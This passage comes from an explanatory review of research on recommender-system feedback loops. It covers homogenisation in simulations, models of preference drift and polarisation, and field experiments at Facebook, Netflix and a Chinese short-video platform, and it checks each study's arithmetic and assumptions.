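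In another set of simulations, users were ten times as likely to respond to items they liked as to items they disliked. When the system filtered items, this made no significant difference to the hidden share, because the system was already showing mostly items it predicted the user would like. When items were chosen at random, the same response pattern made the classifier predict more often that users would like an item, and the hidden share fell. In this model, the narrowing therefore comes from the system's selection of items, and selective responses add little. This conclusion depends on treating a lack of response as missing data. Ana's app counted a skipped article as a mild rejection, and in such a system selective responses could do more to narrow the feed.

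### More alike with unchanged tastes

Collaborative filtering uses some people's choices to recommend items to others, so a narrow selection for one person can affect what others see. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose the untried item with the highest score, calculated by multiplying the value they expected from it by n^−0.8, where n was its position in the list. This position factor is 1 for the top item and 0.16 for the tenth, so users chose the tenth item over the top one only if they expected more than six times as much value from it. Recommendations could therefore change what people chose without changing their tastes.

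Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew the true value of every item to every user. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two users have both chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes ought to make similar choices, so only similarity above the ideal system's level suggests that a recommendation method is making users' choices more alike.

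When Chaney and colleagues trained each method once, after 50 steps, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, all four ordinary methods made users more alike than the ideal system did. This homogenisation kept growing, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Losses were also uneven, and users who got less out of the platform tended to be more similar to their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that mass conformity and niche echo chambers may both arise because the system relies too heavily on what it has already learned about its users.

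Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials of each method instead of ten. Their numbers differed, but they too found much stronger homogenisation with repeated retraining. However, the model trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 steps, and because users never chose the same item twice, they gradually used up its best suggestions. The retrained model started recommending earlier and could draw on new items, so some of the difference may come from users having more recommendations worth following.

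*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, by Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), applied repeated retraining to real MovieLens ratings. In the main simulation, the system recommended 100 films to each user in each of 40 rounds and retrained after every round. Noordeh and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between films, using scores for 1,128 tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". The films users had rated beforehand had an average diversity of 6.75. By the tenth round, recommended films averaged 6.30, about 7 per cent lower, and diversity kept falling.

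The simulated users accepted every recommendation and gave each film exactly the rating that the system had predicted. They could not correct the system by rejecting a film after seeing it, as users can in the model by Sun and colleagues. After the start, the system received no new information about anyone's taste and trained on its own predictions. The simulation therefore shows how retraining behaves when users never contradict the system, which makes it hard to generalise the narrowing to people who do.

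Noordeh and colleagues also tested whether a single user could escape narrow recommendations. They tried several optimisation methods, then gave high ratings to films far from the user's history, and then to random films. None of these significantly increased the diversity of the recommendations. They conclude that escape is infeasible for one person acting alone, although a failed search does not prove that no solution exists. Their result is plausible for collaborative filtering, because one person's ratings do little to change patterns that the system learns from everyone.

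### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

People can also ignore recommendations, and Barlacchi and colleagues varied how often they did so in the 2026 simulation of Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners. Excluding people with patchy records left 1,021 shoppers choosing among 1,448 items and 366 listeners choosing among 9,254 artists. The researchers fitted the eight recommendation methods to the first six months of real data. Six use collaborative filtering alone, and the other two add information about users and items, such as age and product category.

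During the 24 simulated months, each person bought or played as many items each day as their real counterpart had. Each monthly retraining used all the data up to that point in the first year, and from the second year only the latest twelve months and the original training data, to save computing time. Barlacchi and colleagues repeated this five times for each combination of dataset, method and adoption rate. The adoption rates were 0 (never following the recommender), 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent.

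The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items have equal shares and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly everything. On Amazon, the coefficient for total sales per item generally rose with adoption, meaning that demand concentrated more on bestsellers. The largest increase came with SpectralCF, a method that looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. At the end of the two years, the coefficient was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. In a sample of items from the same method, coffee sold 36 per cent more at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent. Every other item in the sample sold less, and electrical outlets fell the most, by 86 per cent.

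Shoppers became most alike with SpectralCF and two other methods, BPR and DCN-V2, where the average Jaccard index more than doubled between zero and full adoption. On Last.fm, the largest rise was about 15 per cent. The catalogue there is much bigger and more fragmented, and listeners' histories already overlap less. On Amazon, ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, sent more purchases towards less popular products.

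Some of this concentration seems to come from the methods themselves rather than from retraining. In the initial test on Amazon data, five of the eight methods each recommended at least 39 per cent of the items. DCN-V2 covered 4 per cent, BPR 7 per cent, and SpectralCF 1.7 per cent, or about 25 products. These last three methods also produced the sharpest rises in concentration. A system that suggests the same 25 products to a thousand people will concentrate their purchases even if its model never changes. Comparing zero with full adoption measures the whole effect of following a recommender, so isolating the effect of retraining would also require simulating a model that stopped learning after the first six months.

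### Why the two comparisons of individual diversity disagree

The Gini coefficient of one person's choices measures how unevenly they divide their attention. A listener who plays four artists 25 times each scores 0, and one who plays them 85, 5, 5 and 5 times scores 0.6. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, compared these scores across adoption rates after two simulated years on Amazon. The average individual Gini was between 11 and 35 per cent lower at full adoption than at zero, depending on the method. The paper concluded that the feedback loop makes individual consumption more diverse.

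In the 2026 paper, the monthly trend points the other way, since individual users' consumption narrowed at every adoption rate. Both results can be true, as these invented scores show:

| | First month | Last month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows recommendations | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Always follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

Both people's consumption becomes more uneven between the first month and the last. If we compare them only in the last month, recommendations appear to increase diversity, because the person who follows them has the more even consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues found broadly this pattern. The adoption rate mainly changed how uneven users' consumption was at the start, and the later rise in unevenness was similar across adoption rates.

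They call the apparent gain in diversity illusory, which goes too far for a question about causes, because the users who never follow recommendations are the control group. In the invented example, the recommender lowers the score by 0.20 in both months, so it contributes nothing to the increase.

Another objection to the gain in diversity is that the score measures how evenly people spread their choices, not how many different items they choose. It counts only items that a person has chosen at least once, so someone who divides their listening equally between two artists scores 0, the same as someone who divides it equally between two hundred. In the 2025 simulations, a method called LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products. The individual Gini still fell by about 11 per cent, while the similarity between users rose by up to 110 per cent. People were spreading their purchases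 more evenly over much the same products. The 2026 paper includes a similar warning about SpectralCF on Last.fm, where listeners redistributed their attention among artists they already knew and discovered few new ones.

### How much comes from the simulated user's habits

The narrowing at zero adoption cannot come from recommendations. Its likeliest source is the way Barlacchi and colleagues simulate independent choice. Besides their own past favourites, users consider items that are popular with everyone (40 per cent of the candidates) and items they have never tried (20 per cent). The user then scores each item i as follows:

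score = constant + G · log(1 + sales of i) + λ / (1 + sales of i) + random noise

The term with λ gives rare items a small boost. G is the user's own Gini coefficient, so popularity attracts users more strongly the more concentrated their past choices are. Suppose one item has 1,000 sales and another has 10. Without the noise and the boost for rare items, and at the middling setting for how closely choices follow scores (τ = 1 in the model), a user with a G of 0.3 is about 4 times as likely to pick the bestseller as the other item, and a user with a G of 0.6 is about 15 times as likely. If buying bestsellers makes the user's history more uneven, G rises and bestsellers attract them still more, which creates a small feedback loop even without a recommender. Popularity creates another loop, because everyone's purchases raise the sales figures that guide later choices.

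The formula has no term for personal taste. In the model, a listener who prefers jazz to metal differs from one with the opposite preference only in the artists each has already played. The zero-adoption baseline therefore represents people who follow habit and popularity, and real people might choose differently if left alone. The 2025 paper notes that the choice model leaves out price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty, and it calls for checks against real behaviour over time.

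The measure may add to the trend because the scores describe a person's accumulated history. Suppose a listener always gives half of their plays to one favourite artist and spreads the rest over ten others. After four plays, the counts might be 2, 1 and 1, which gives a Gini of 0.17. After 20 plays, they might be 10 for the favourite and 1 for each of the others, which gives 0.41. The score has more than doubled, although the listener's habits have not changed, because the favourite has had more time to stand out. This effect fades as histories grow, so the six months of real data at the start would already have weakened it. It would still raise scores at every adoption rate, which matches the simulation results. On Last.fm, the rise was fastest at the beginning and then levelled off, which fits this explanation, though saturating habits would produce much the same pattern.

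### Narrower consumption is not political polarisation

These simulations measure which films a system hides, which products people buy and how often they play the same artist. None of them shows political polarisation. Sun and colleagues and Chaney and colleagues both keep users' preferences fixed, so no one in their simulations can become more extreme. On Amazon, the loop made shoppers' purchases more alike, which if anything is a move away from separate groups.

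The mechanism could nevertheless make a population look polarised in a platform's records. Imagine two readers who both enjoy left-wing and right-wing columns. By chance, one clicks more on left-wing columns in the first week and the other more on right-wing ones. A system that filters without exploring could then hide half of what each of them would enjoy. A year later, their click histories resemble those of committed partisans, although neither has changed their mind. A researcher who inferred their opinions from clicks would find a divide that a survey of the two would not. The filtered feeds would divide the readers themselves only if what they saw also changed what they liked or believed, which is preference drift.

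## What happens when recommendations change tastes

Three models add preference drift to a learning feed, each with a more realistic system or user than the one before. In all three, tastes can become extreme, mostly because of a shared assumption that people come to like something more if they already like it and less if they don't.

### Interest that rises with clicks

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in each item as a number. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), so an interest of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, 1 means 73 per cent and 5 means more than 99 per cent. Each time the feed shows the item, interest rises by a fixed step if the user clicks and falls by the same step if they don't. With a step of 0.01 and an interest of 1, the average change is 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about +0.0046. At an interest of −1 it is about −0.0046, so interest tends to move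 further from 0.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest "weakly degenerate" if it eventually passes any limit, however high, even if it later returns. This only requires that an interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and one below it a chance of falling. They call an interest "strongly degenerate" if it moves to an extreme and stays there. This also requires that the size of each change is capped and that an interest far from zero moves further away on average, by an amount that doesn't shrink to nothing.

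Weak degeneracy is a very mild condition. It would be met even if people tired of what they clicked on, so that clicks lowered their interest and passes raised it. Their interest would hover around zero, but given unlimited time, a long enough chance run of clicks or passes would still carry it past any limit. Only strong degeneracy resembles an echo chamber.

In the simulation, the feed showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Starting interests lay between −1 and 1, and each item had its own step, a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues state that every interest must run to an extreme in this set-up, but their strong condition holds only for items with a positive step, which is about half of them. They compared five recommenders:

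- Random choice ignored the user.
- The oracle knew the user's current interests and showed the five strongest.
- The "optimal oracle" knew the steps and showed the five items with the largest.
- UCB, a standard bandit method, tried every item once and then favoured those with high click rates or few showings.
- Thompson sampling, another bandit method, drew a plausible click rate for each item from its past results and showed the five highest.

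Averaged over 30 runs, interests moved away from their starting values fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. The differences arise mainly from how much each system concentrates on a few items. Random choice shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, which can move an interest by 2.5 at most. A feed that always shows the same five items can move each of those interests by 50. An accurate greedy system tends to repeat items in this way because it picks those the user will probably click on, and the clicks keep them at the top of its ranking. The distance measure also magnifies the differences because it squares each movement before adding them up, so one interest that moves by 50 counts as much as 400 that move by 2.5.

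The plain oracle came second because it favours whatever the user liked at the start, and interest in those items may grow slowly. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to its rankings, items in which interest grew faster could appear, rise to the top and stay there. Some noise therefore made interests run away faster than no noise did, but past a certain level, more noise slowed them down. In the anchored model of one reader, exploration could only reduce the distortion, because the feed chose between only two positions.

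New items help because a feed with a fixed catalogue must show at least one item over and over. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how many times it shows any one item. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps. When the catalogue grew slowly, from 100 to 600 items, random choice stopped the runaway change in tastes and UCB nearly did. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, one for each slot. The two oracles never stopped it, because they kept showing old favourites even when new items were available.

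This remedy may not work for news, because an "item" in the model can be a whole category. A news site publishes new articles all day, but if a reader is interested in articles attacking the government in general, another one is not a new item. The model also has little empirical support so far. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to film ratings from MovieLens, the results were inconclusive and depended on how they estimated interest.

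### A learned profile that never settles

In this model, the system learns nothing about other cookery videos from a click on one. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) criticised this because collaborative filtering relies on similarities between items. Their system uses matrix factorisation. It describes each item by a fixed list of numbers, x, and the user by a list of the same length, u, which it learns from feedback. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score. A higher score raises both the predicted chance that the user will like the item and the chance that the system will show it.

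The user's real chance of liking the item differs from the prediction:

real chance = predicted chance + γ · α · r(score), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how impressionable the user is, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones. It is strongest at scores of about ±0.7 and fades for items on which the user already has a firm opinion. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 per cent chance but the real one is 79 per cent. At a score of −0.5, it predicts 38 per cent and the real chance is 21 per cent.

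When an item gets more likes than the system predicted, the system raises its score, but the higher score creates a new gap between predicted and actual likes. The gap disappears for every item only if u is zero, when all scores are zero and every item has a 50 per cent chance of being liked. This is the only fixed point, provided that the items vary in all the features the system uses.

The fixed point is unstable. If u is slightly away from zero, it moves towards items with positive scores and away from items with negative scores, and both movements take it further in its current direction. The expected change in u is the sum of c · (u·x) · x over all items, where every c is positive. Its component in the direction of u is proportional to the sum of c · (u·x)², which cannot be negative. So u gets longer with every expected update. Kalimeris and colleagues call this preference amplification,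 and leave open how fast it happens.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and music ratings. Predicted chances moved towards 0 or 1, and the system increasingly recommended items that matched its initial estimate of the user's tastes. In one version, 1 per cent of the items represented objectionable content, for which the user had a slight initial taste. The user's chance of seeing this content kept rising, even when its share of the catalogue was reduced to 0.1 per cent, because ordinary items with similar features led to it.

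The equation for the real chance is the model's weak point. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) object that it lets the system's estimate directly change the user's real preferences, which may get the causation wrong. Under this equation, if the system revised its estimate of Ana's interest in science without showing her anything, her real interest would change too. The equation also rules out a user who dislikes something the system rates highly, so a mistaken first guess becomes correct immediately.

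### The Facebook experiment

Kalimeris and colleagues report an experiment on a Facebook video recommender. They identified users for whom videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules, made up more than a quarter of what they saw over a week. For 37,000 of these users, the system cut the ranking scores of these videos to a tenth. A control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the users with the changed ranking saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by as much as 2 per cent.

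The experiment shows that a platform can reduce exposure to borderline videos without losing engagement, but it does not test whether the feed had changed anyone's tastes. Nobody measured what these users liked before the feed started showing them such videos, and there was no comparison group whose feed did not learn from their choices. If the feed had led users to like the videos, removing most of the videos should have lowered engagement, at least at first.

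The rise fits better with a system that had overestimated a fixed taste. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the work for general readers, mentions that a system may amplify interactions that do not reflect true preferences, or that the preferences may have drifted. Another possibility is that people enjoy watching such videos but hesitate to like or comment on them publicly.

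### Tastes that turn towards liked items

Interests in the first model and the learned vector in the second can grow without limit. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, avoid this by treating a taste as a direction. The user is an arrow p of length 1 and each item is an arrow q of length 1. Affinity is the product p·q, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). After the user sees an item, the new taste points in the direction of

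p + η · affinity · q

where η is the step size. The taste turns towards an item the user likes and away from one the user dislikes, and it turns in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

If the feed keeps showing the same item, the affinity aₜ after t showings follows from

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) · (1/a₀² − 1)

Take an initial affinity of 0.20 and a step size of 0.1. The bracket on the right is 1/0.04 − 1 = 24. After 20 showings, the factor in front of it is 1.1^(−40), or 0.0221, so the right-hand side is 0.53 and the affinity is 1/√1.53, or about 0.81. (The paper's displayed formula has −t in the exponent, which would give 0.47, but its proof gives −2t.)

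| Showings | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild liking at first | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Mild dislike at first | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.81 | −0.99 |

A system with these users hardly needs to personalise. It can repeat any item the user likes at all until the user's taste matches it almost perfectly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total affinity lost by doing this, compared with a perfect match from the start, stays below a fixed amount however long the feed runs. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a feed matched the user's original tastes.

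The effect on a whole population depends on the catalogue. If everyone gets the item closest to their taste, people's tastes converge on the available items and lose their initial variety. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. With only two opposite items, the population splits into two opposed camps. With items in many directions, it forms many clusters, losing variety without polarising.

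### Keeping a taste where it is

Dean and Morgenstern then ask whether a feed can recommend items without changing a user's tastes. Always showing the item closest to the user's taste fails, because the taste moves to that item. They propose choosing at random among several items around the taste, so that their effects on it cancel out.

If a user's taste points north and the catalogue has one item 30 degrees to the east and another 30 degrees to the west, showing each half of the time keeps the taste close to north on average. When the taste drifts east, the combined pull of the two items brings it back. With items 60 degrees either side, equal exposure no longer keeps the taste near north. A user who drifts slightly east likes the eastern item more and the western one less, so the combined pull moves the taste further east. The limit in this symmetrical case is 45 degrees either side of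 north.

In general, the items must surround the user's taste, and the feed must not show any one of them too often. No two items may be so different that liking one means disliking the other. The system must also know the user's starting taste or infer it from early ratings, although showing the user an item to get a rating changes their taste a little. The proof also assumes that users become less impressionable over time. If they stayed equally impressionable (a constant step size), their tastes would keep jumping about.

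If the mix of recommended items is centred exactly on a person's starting taste, the total departure from that taste grows only with the logarithm of time, rather than in proportion to time as it does when a single item is repeated. The starting taste is what the person likes when the policy begins, so it includes any effects of earlier recommendations.

### The same psychology with one feed for everyone

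Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which applies it to political opinions, with one dimension per topic. That model has no personalisation, so everyone receives every message. The rule is based on biased assimilation, the tendency to accept views one agrees with and react against the rest.

Two voters whose opinions are only 20 degrees apart can end up about 100 degrees apart after seeing the same campaign message repeatedly. If one starts at 80 degrees from the message and the other at 100, the first agrees with it slightly (an affinity of 0.17) and the second disagrees slightly. With a step size of 0.1, 20 repeats of the message move them to about 40 and 140 degrees.

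Messages can polarise people even without a campaign behind them. Hązła and colleagues prove that if everyone sees the same series of random messages, any two people end up in either full agreement or total opposition. This holds for two or more topics and any step size. On average, a message leaves the angle between two people's opinions unchanged, but individual messages keep moving it up or down until it reaches 0 or 180 degrees. Two people who start 60 degrees apart therefore have a one-in-three chance (60/180) of ending up as opposites. If opinions are spread symmetrically at the start, the population splits into two camps of roughly equal size.

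The two camps also disagree about everything at once. In one simulation of 500 people, an advertiser repeatedly links a new product to one of three political topics. After five repeats, the simulated people have split over the product and become more polarised on the political topics too.

In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) proved that two camps also form if people react only to whether they agree with a message, not how strongly, and if people influence one another as well. But when all messages are at right angles to each other, as when each concerns a single topic, only a weaker form of polarisation occurs, and from almost every starting point opinions never settle permanently into two camps. According to *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024), several topics and a modest degree of biased assimilation are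 enough to align people's opinions across issues, even if they exchange views only with each other.

These results complicate the measurement of algorithmic polarisation, because the effect of learning can change sign depending on which random, non-learning feed is used for comparison. Suppose that opinions start evenly spread and that a personalised feed with a varied catalogue produces many clusters. One random feed shared by everyone produces two opposed camps, so the personalised feed reduces polarisation by comparison. But if each person had a separate random feed, opinions in this model would remain evenly spread, since nothing would coordinate people's reactions. Compared with that, the personalised feed makes people cluster, which increases polarisation if clustering counts as a step towards it.

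Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong. In the model, a message and its exact opposite have the same effect on everyone, so nobody can persuade an opponent directly. A campaigner must first approach the opponent through topics on which the two agree. They also cite research that found less polarisation in some settings after people encountered conflicting views, a result their model cannot reproduce.

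### The objection that drift is assumed

Whether tastes become extreme thus depends on a rule the modeller chose. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between modellers who borrow such a rule from earlier theory and those who learn one from data. Dean, Dong and colleagues reviewed models of recommender systems in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) and found that researchers had mostly used the models to anticipate or control effects on society, and much less to monitor what happens on real platforms.

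Curmei and colleagues argue that a rule for how tastes change should at least rest on findings from psychology, and they turn three classic ones into equations. Mere exposure is the tendency to like familiar things more. In their version, each showing moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not the person liked it. Hedonic adaptation returns people to a personal baseline after a time. Operant conditioning moves a person's taste towards items that turn out better than expected and away from disappointing ones.

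| Rule | Someone who mildly likes a topic and keeps seeing it | Someone who mildly dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and passes (Jiang and colleagues) | Interest tends to grow, though chance can reverse it | Interest tends to fall, though chance can reverse it |
| Turning (Dean and Morgenstern) | Comes to love it | Comes to hate it |
| Mere exposure | Comes to love it | Comes to love it |
| Hedonic adaptation | Returns to baseline | Returns to baseline |
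| Operant conditioning | Likes it more, then loses interest | Depends on what they expected |

Under operant conditioning, the cycle arises because the user's expectations adjust to what they have been shown. While the recommendations are better than expected, the user likes them more and more. Once they stop exceeding expectations, a slightly disappointing item lowers the user's interest, and the feed keeps showing the same kind of thing until the user is completely bored. Later, by chance, another topic exceeds the user's lowered expectations and the cycle restarts. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature, so they treat the cycles as a prediction to test.

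They prove that tastes stay within limits under all three rules and any mixture of them, so they criticise the model by Jiang and colleagues, in which interest can grow for ever. The criticism is fair as psychology, but it does not rule out echo chambers, because once interest reaches 5, the user already clicks more than 99% of the time and further growth hardly changes anything. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold for interest on a limited scale, where "running to an extreme" means approaching the end of the scale.

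The choice of rule matters more for whether people move apart. Under mere exposure, each item that two people both see reduces the difference between their tastes by the same fraction. If the fraction is 10 per cent, 20 shared items remove 88 per cent of the difference. Under biased assimilation, by contrast, showing the two voters the same message 20 times drove them from 20 to 100 degrees apart. Combining mere exposure with hedonic adaptation gives the same equation as for the anchored reader, whose opinion a feed can shift only by a limited amount.

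*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in which people get bored of their favourites, so very accurate recommendations reduce their satisfaction in the long run. In the study, a little randomness helps people find new tastes before they tire of the old ones.

### What experiments have measured

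Psychologists have found that more exposure to something can raise or lower its appeal, though they have mostly studied short periods. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other experiments, liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute, and liking for a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These experiments do not show what months of recommendations do.

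The classic experiments on recommender systems test how the predicted rating a site displays affects people's own ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory studies, in two of which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Viewers' ratings moved towards the rating the system displayed, and moved further the more the researchers had raised or lowered it. The effect depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that people treated the rating as information and did not just copy a number.

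These ratings can distort the feedback loop because a system that trains on them partly learns from its own predictions. But the measurements came straight after viewing, so they do not show a lasting change in taste. The studies also changed the number shown beside a programme, while the models of drift are about repeated exposure to the content itself.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week randomised experiment at Netflix to check estimates of how recommendations affect what people choose. The service showed each of eight groups, with about a million users each, more titles from one category, such as unscripted programmes or films, in place of some titles from other categories. This design can show whether tastes changed only if researchers also track choices after the extra exposure ends, since people may watch a title simply because it is easy to find.

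*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether recommendations change tastes, using 50 simulated users run by a language model. The recommender offered them only action and horror films. As the simulated users scrolled, and especially after 20 pages, they tended to rate such films higher and very different films lower. The simulation can therefore reproduce the exposure effect, but the language model may have learned this pattern from texts about people, so the result is not independent evidence about people.

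### Did the feed find a taste or create one?

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines what happened after a temporary change in what a feed showed people. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, the ranking system gave these clips a small bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls.

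The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the treated group's feeds was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.5 per cent higher, while the share of civic news fell by 0.9 per cent. These shifts are small in absolute terms, with gaming rising from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommendations, but they followed from a change to the ranking of about one video per user, on a platform that shows the average person 400 a day.

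Luo and colleagues believe the boosted clips revealed a taste for celebrity videos that the system had underestimated in some users because it seldom showed them any. To separate the feed's behaviour from the users', they split viewing into two parts:

share of videos played = share recommended × rate at which users play what the feed recommends

The first part shifted towards categories that fans of celebrity videos also tend to watch, which suggests that the system had updated its model of the users. The second part also rose in almost every category, which either better matching or a greater desire to watch videos would explain.

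The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in exposure can alter a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence about why. The categories that grew most were gaming and astrology, while celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign. The ranking system takes the time of day into account, so some of the change may have occurred because treated users watched more late at night.

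Researchers also cannot tell from the records whether users already had the taste or acquired it from the clips and the recommendations that followed, because in both cases the system records more plays and recommends more of the same. To find out, they would need to measure people's tastes outside the feed, before the campaign and again after any novelty had worn off. Waiting that long is difficult in practice. As Barlacchi and colleagues point out, experiments on live platforms tend to be short and depend on what the platform allows.

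## Models with many users, social ties and content creators

On a real platform, everyone's choices train the same recommendation algorithm. Users also influence one another, and content creators adjust their content to what finds an audience. Models that include these links give conflicting results about the effect of feedback between users and the algorithm. In some, users split into camps because they see too much content like their own, and in others because they see too little.

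### People who mostly meet their own kind

The simplest many-user model contains only people who meet and compromise, with no articles or videos. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) simulates 500 people who meet in pairs and whose opinions are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. When two people meet, both adopt the average of their opinions if the difference is no more than a tolerance ε, and otherwise neither changes. If people meet at random and ε is above about 0.3, the population ends in agreement.

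A platform that suggests like-minded contacts changes who meets whom. Sîrbu and colleagues picked the first person at random and the second according to the gap between their opinions:

chance of meeting a person ∝ 1 / (gap between opinions)^γ

At γ = 0, meetings are random. At γ = 1, someone 0.1 away in opinion is three times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.3 away, and at γ = 1.6 nearly six times as likely. With a tolerance of 0.35, random meetings produce a single group, but extra groups start to appear once γ reaches about 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.32, extra groups appear before γ reaches 1, and the average number of groups is close to two at γ = 1.6.

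The split probably comes from the order in which people's opinions converge. When people meet at random, someone at 0.4 soon compromises with people at 0.6 or 0.7, and the middle of the scale stays populated long enough to draw in people from both ends. When similar people meet more often, they compromise with near neighbours first and form local clusters. If the tolerance is 0.35, clusters at 0.3 and 0.7 are too far apart to influence each other, and nobody is left in between to connect them.

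Meetings in this model never push two people apart. If the population ends as two equal groups at 0.25 and 0.75, the average gap between two people falls from 0.33 to 0.25, and surveys before and after would show that disagreement had fallen. But random meetings would have reduced the gap to zero, so compared with them, the selection rule has caused polarisation.

Favouring meetings between similar people also slows agreement. With a tolerance above 0.4, every simulated population eventually agreed, but the number of meetings this took rose steeply with γ. If two tight groups of 250 people sit 0.3 apart and γ is 1, only about one meeting in 3,000 is between members of different groups. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that a real population might never have enough time to reach the consensus the model predicts.

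### Camps among people without tastes

This system reads users' opinions directly instead of learning from their choices. *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) models a system that learns from clicks. Users start with no preferences and repeatedly click on items, and the chance of each click depends on what everyone has clicked so far. Two exponents control this chance. The similarity bias α determines how much more weight the system gives to users with similar histories, and the popularity bias β determines how strongly each user's most-clicked items outweigh the rest.

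Suppose a user has given 60 per cent of their clicks to one item and 40 per cent to another. Considering only that user's history, β = 2 gives the leading item 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent, of the next clicks, so its lead grows. With β = 0.5 it gets 55 per cent, so its lead shrinks. When β is below 1, everyone ends up clicking on all items equally often, and when it is above 1, each user ends up clicking on a single item.

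Whether users share that item depends on α. Suppose there are 100 listeners and two artists. Twenty listeners give 95 per cent of their plays to artist A and the other 80 give 95 per cent to artist B, so the similarity between the groups is about 0.1 on a scale where identical histories score 1. Suppose also that β is so high that each listener counts only through their favourite artist. With α = 0.5, the system sends the smaller group to artist A only 44 per cent of the time, and the group merges into the majority. With α = 2, it sends them to artist A 96 per cent of the time, slightly above their original 95 per cent, so their preference for A grows stronger.

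For large populations the boundary is again at 1. Above it, consensus is possible but very unlikely. At the extreme, where each user learns only from their own history, ten users choosing among five items would all settle on the same one about once in two million runs. The division comes entirely from early chance clicks, so it is a case of path dependence across a whole population. Bellina and colleagues call the result polarisation, but it is closer to a set of separate filter bubbles because the favourite items need not be opposites.

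Textbook collaborative filtering has α = β = 1, which is on the boundary, where users develop favourites without giving up everything else. Bellina and colleagues think this is the best setting for a recommender. When they compared the model with listening records from Last.fm, with β set to 1, an α of around 2 fitted best. The match was partial, and it is weak evidence that recommendations shaped those records, because real listeners' own tastes, which the model leaves out, could produce the same patterns.

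### Creators who follow their audience

In both of these models, the set of opinions or items is fixed. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lets the content change too. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes are arrows and affinity runs from −1 to 1, but each creator's style is also an arrow. Each round has three steps.

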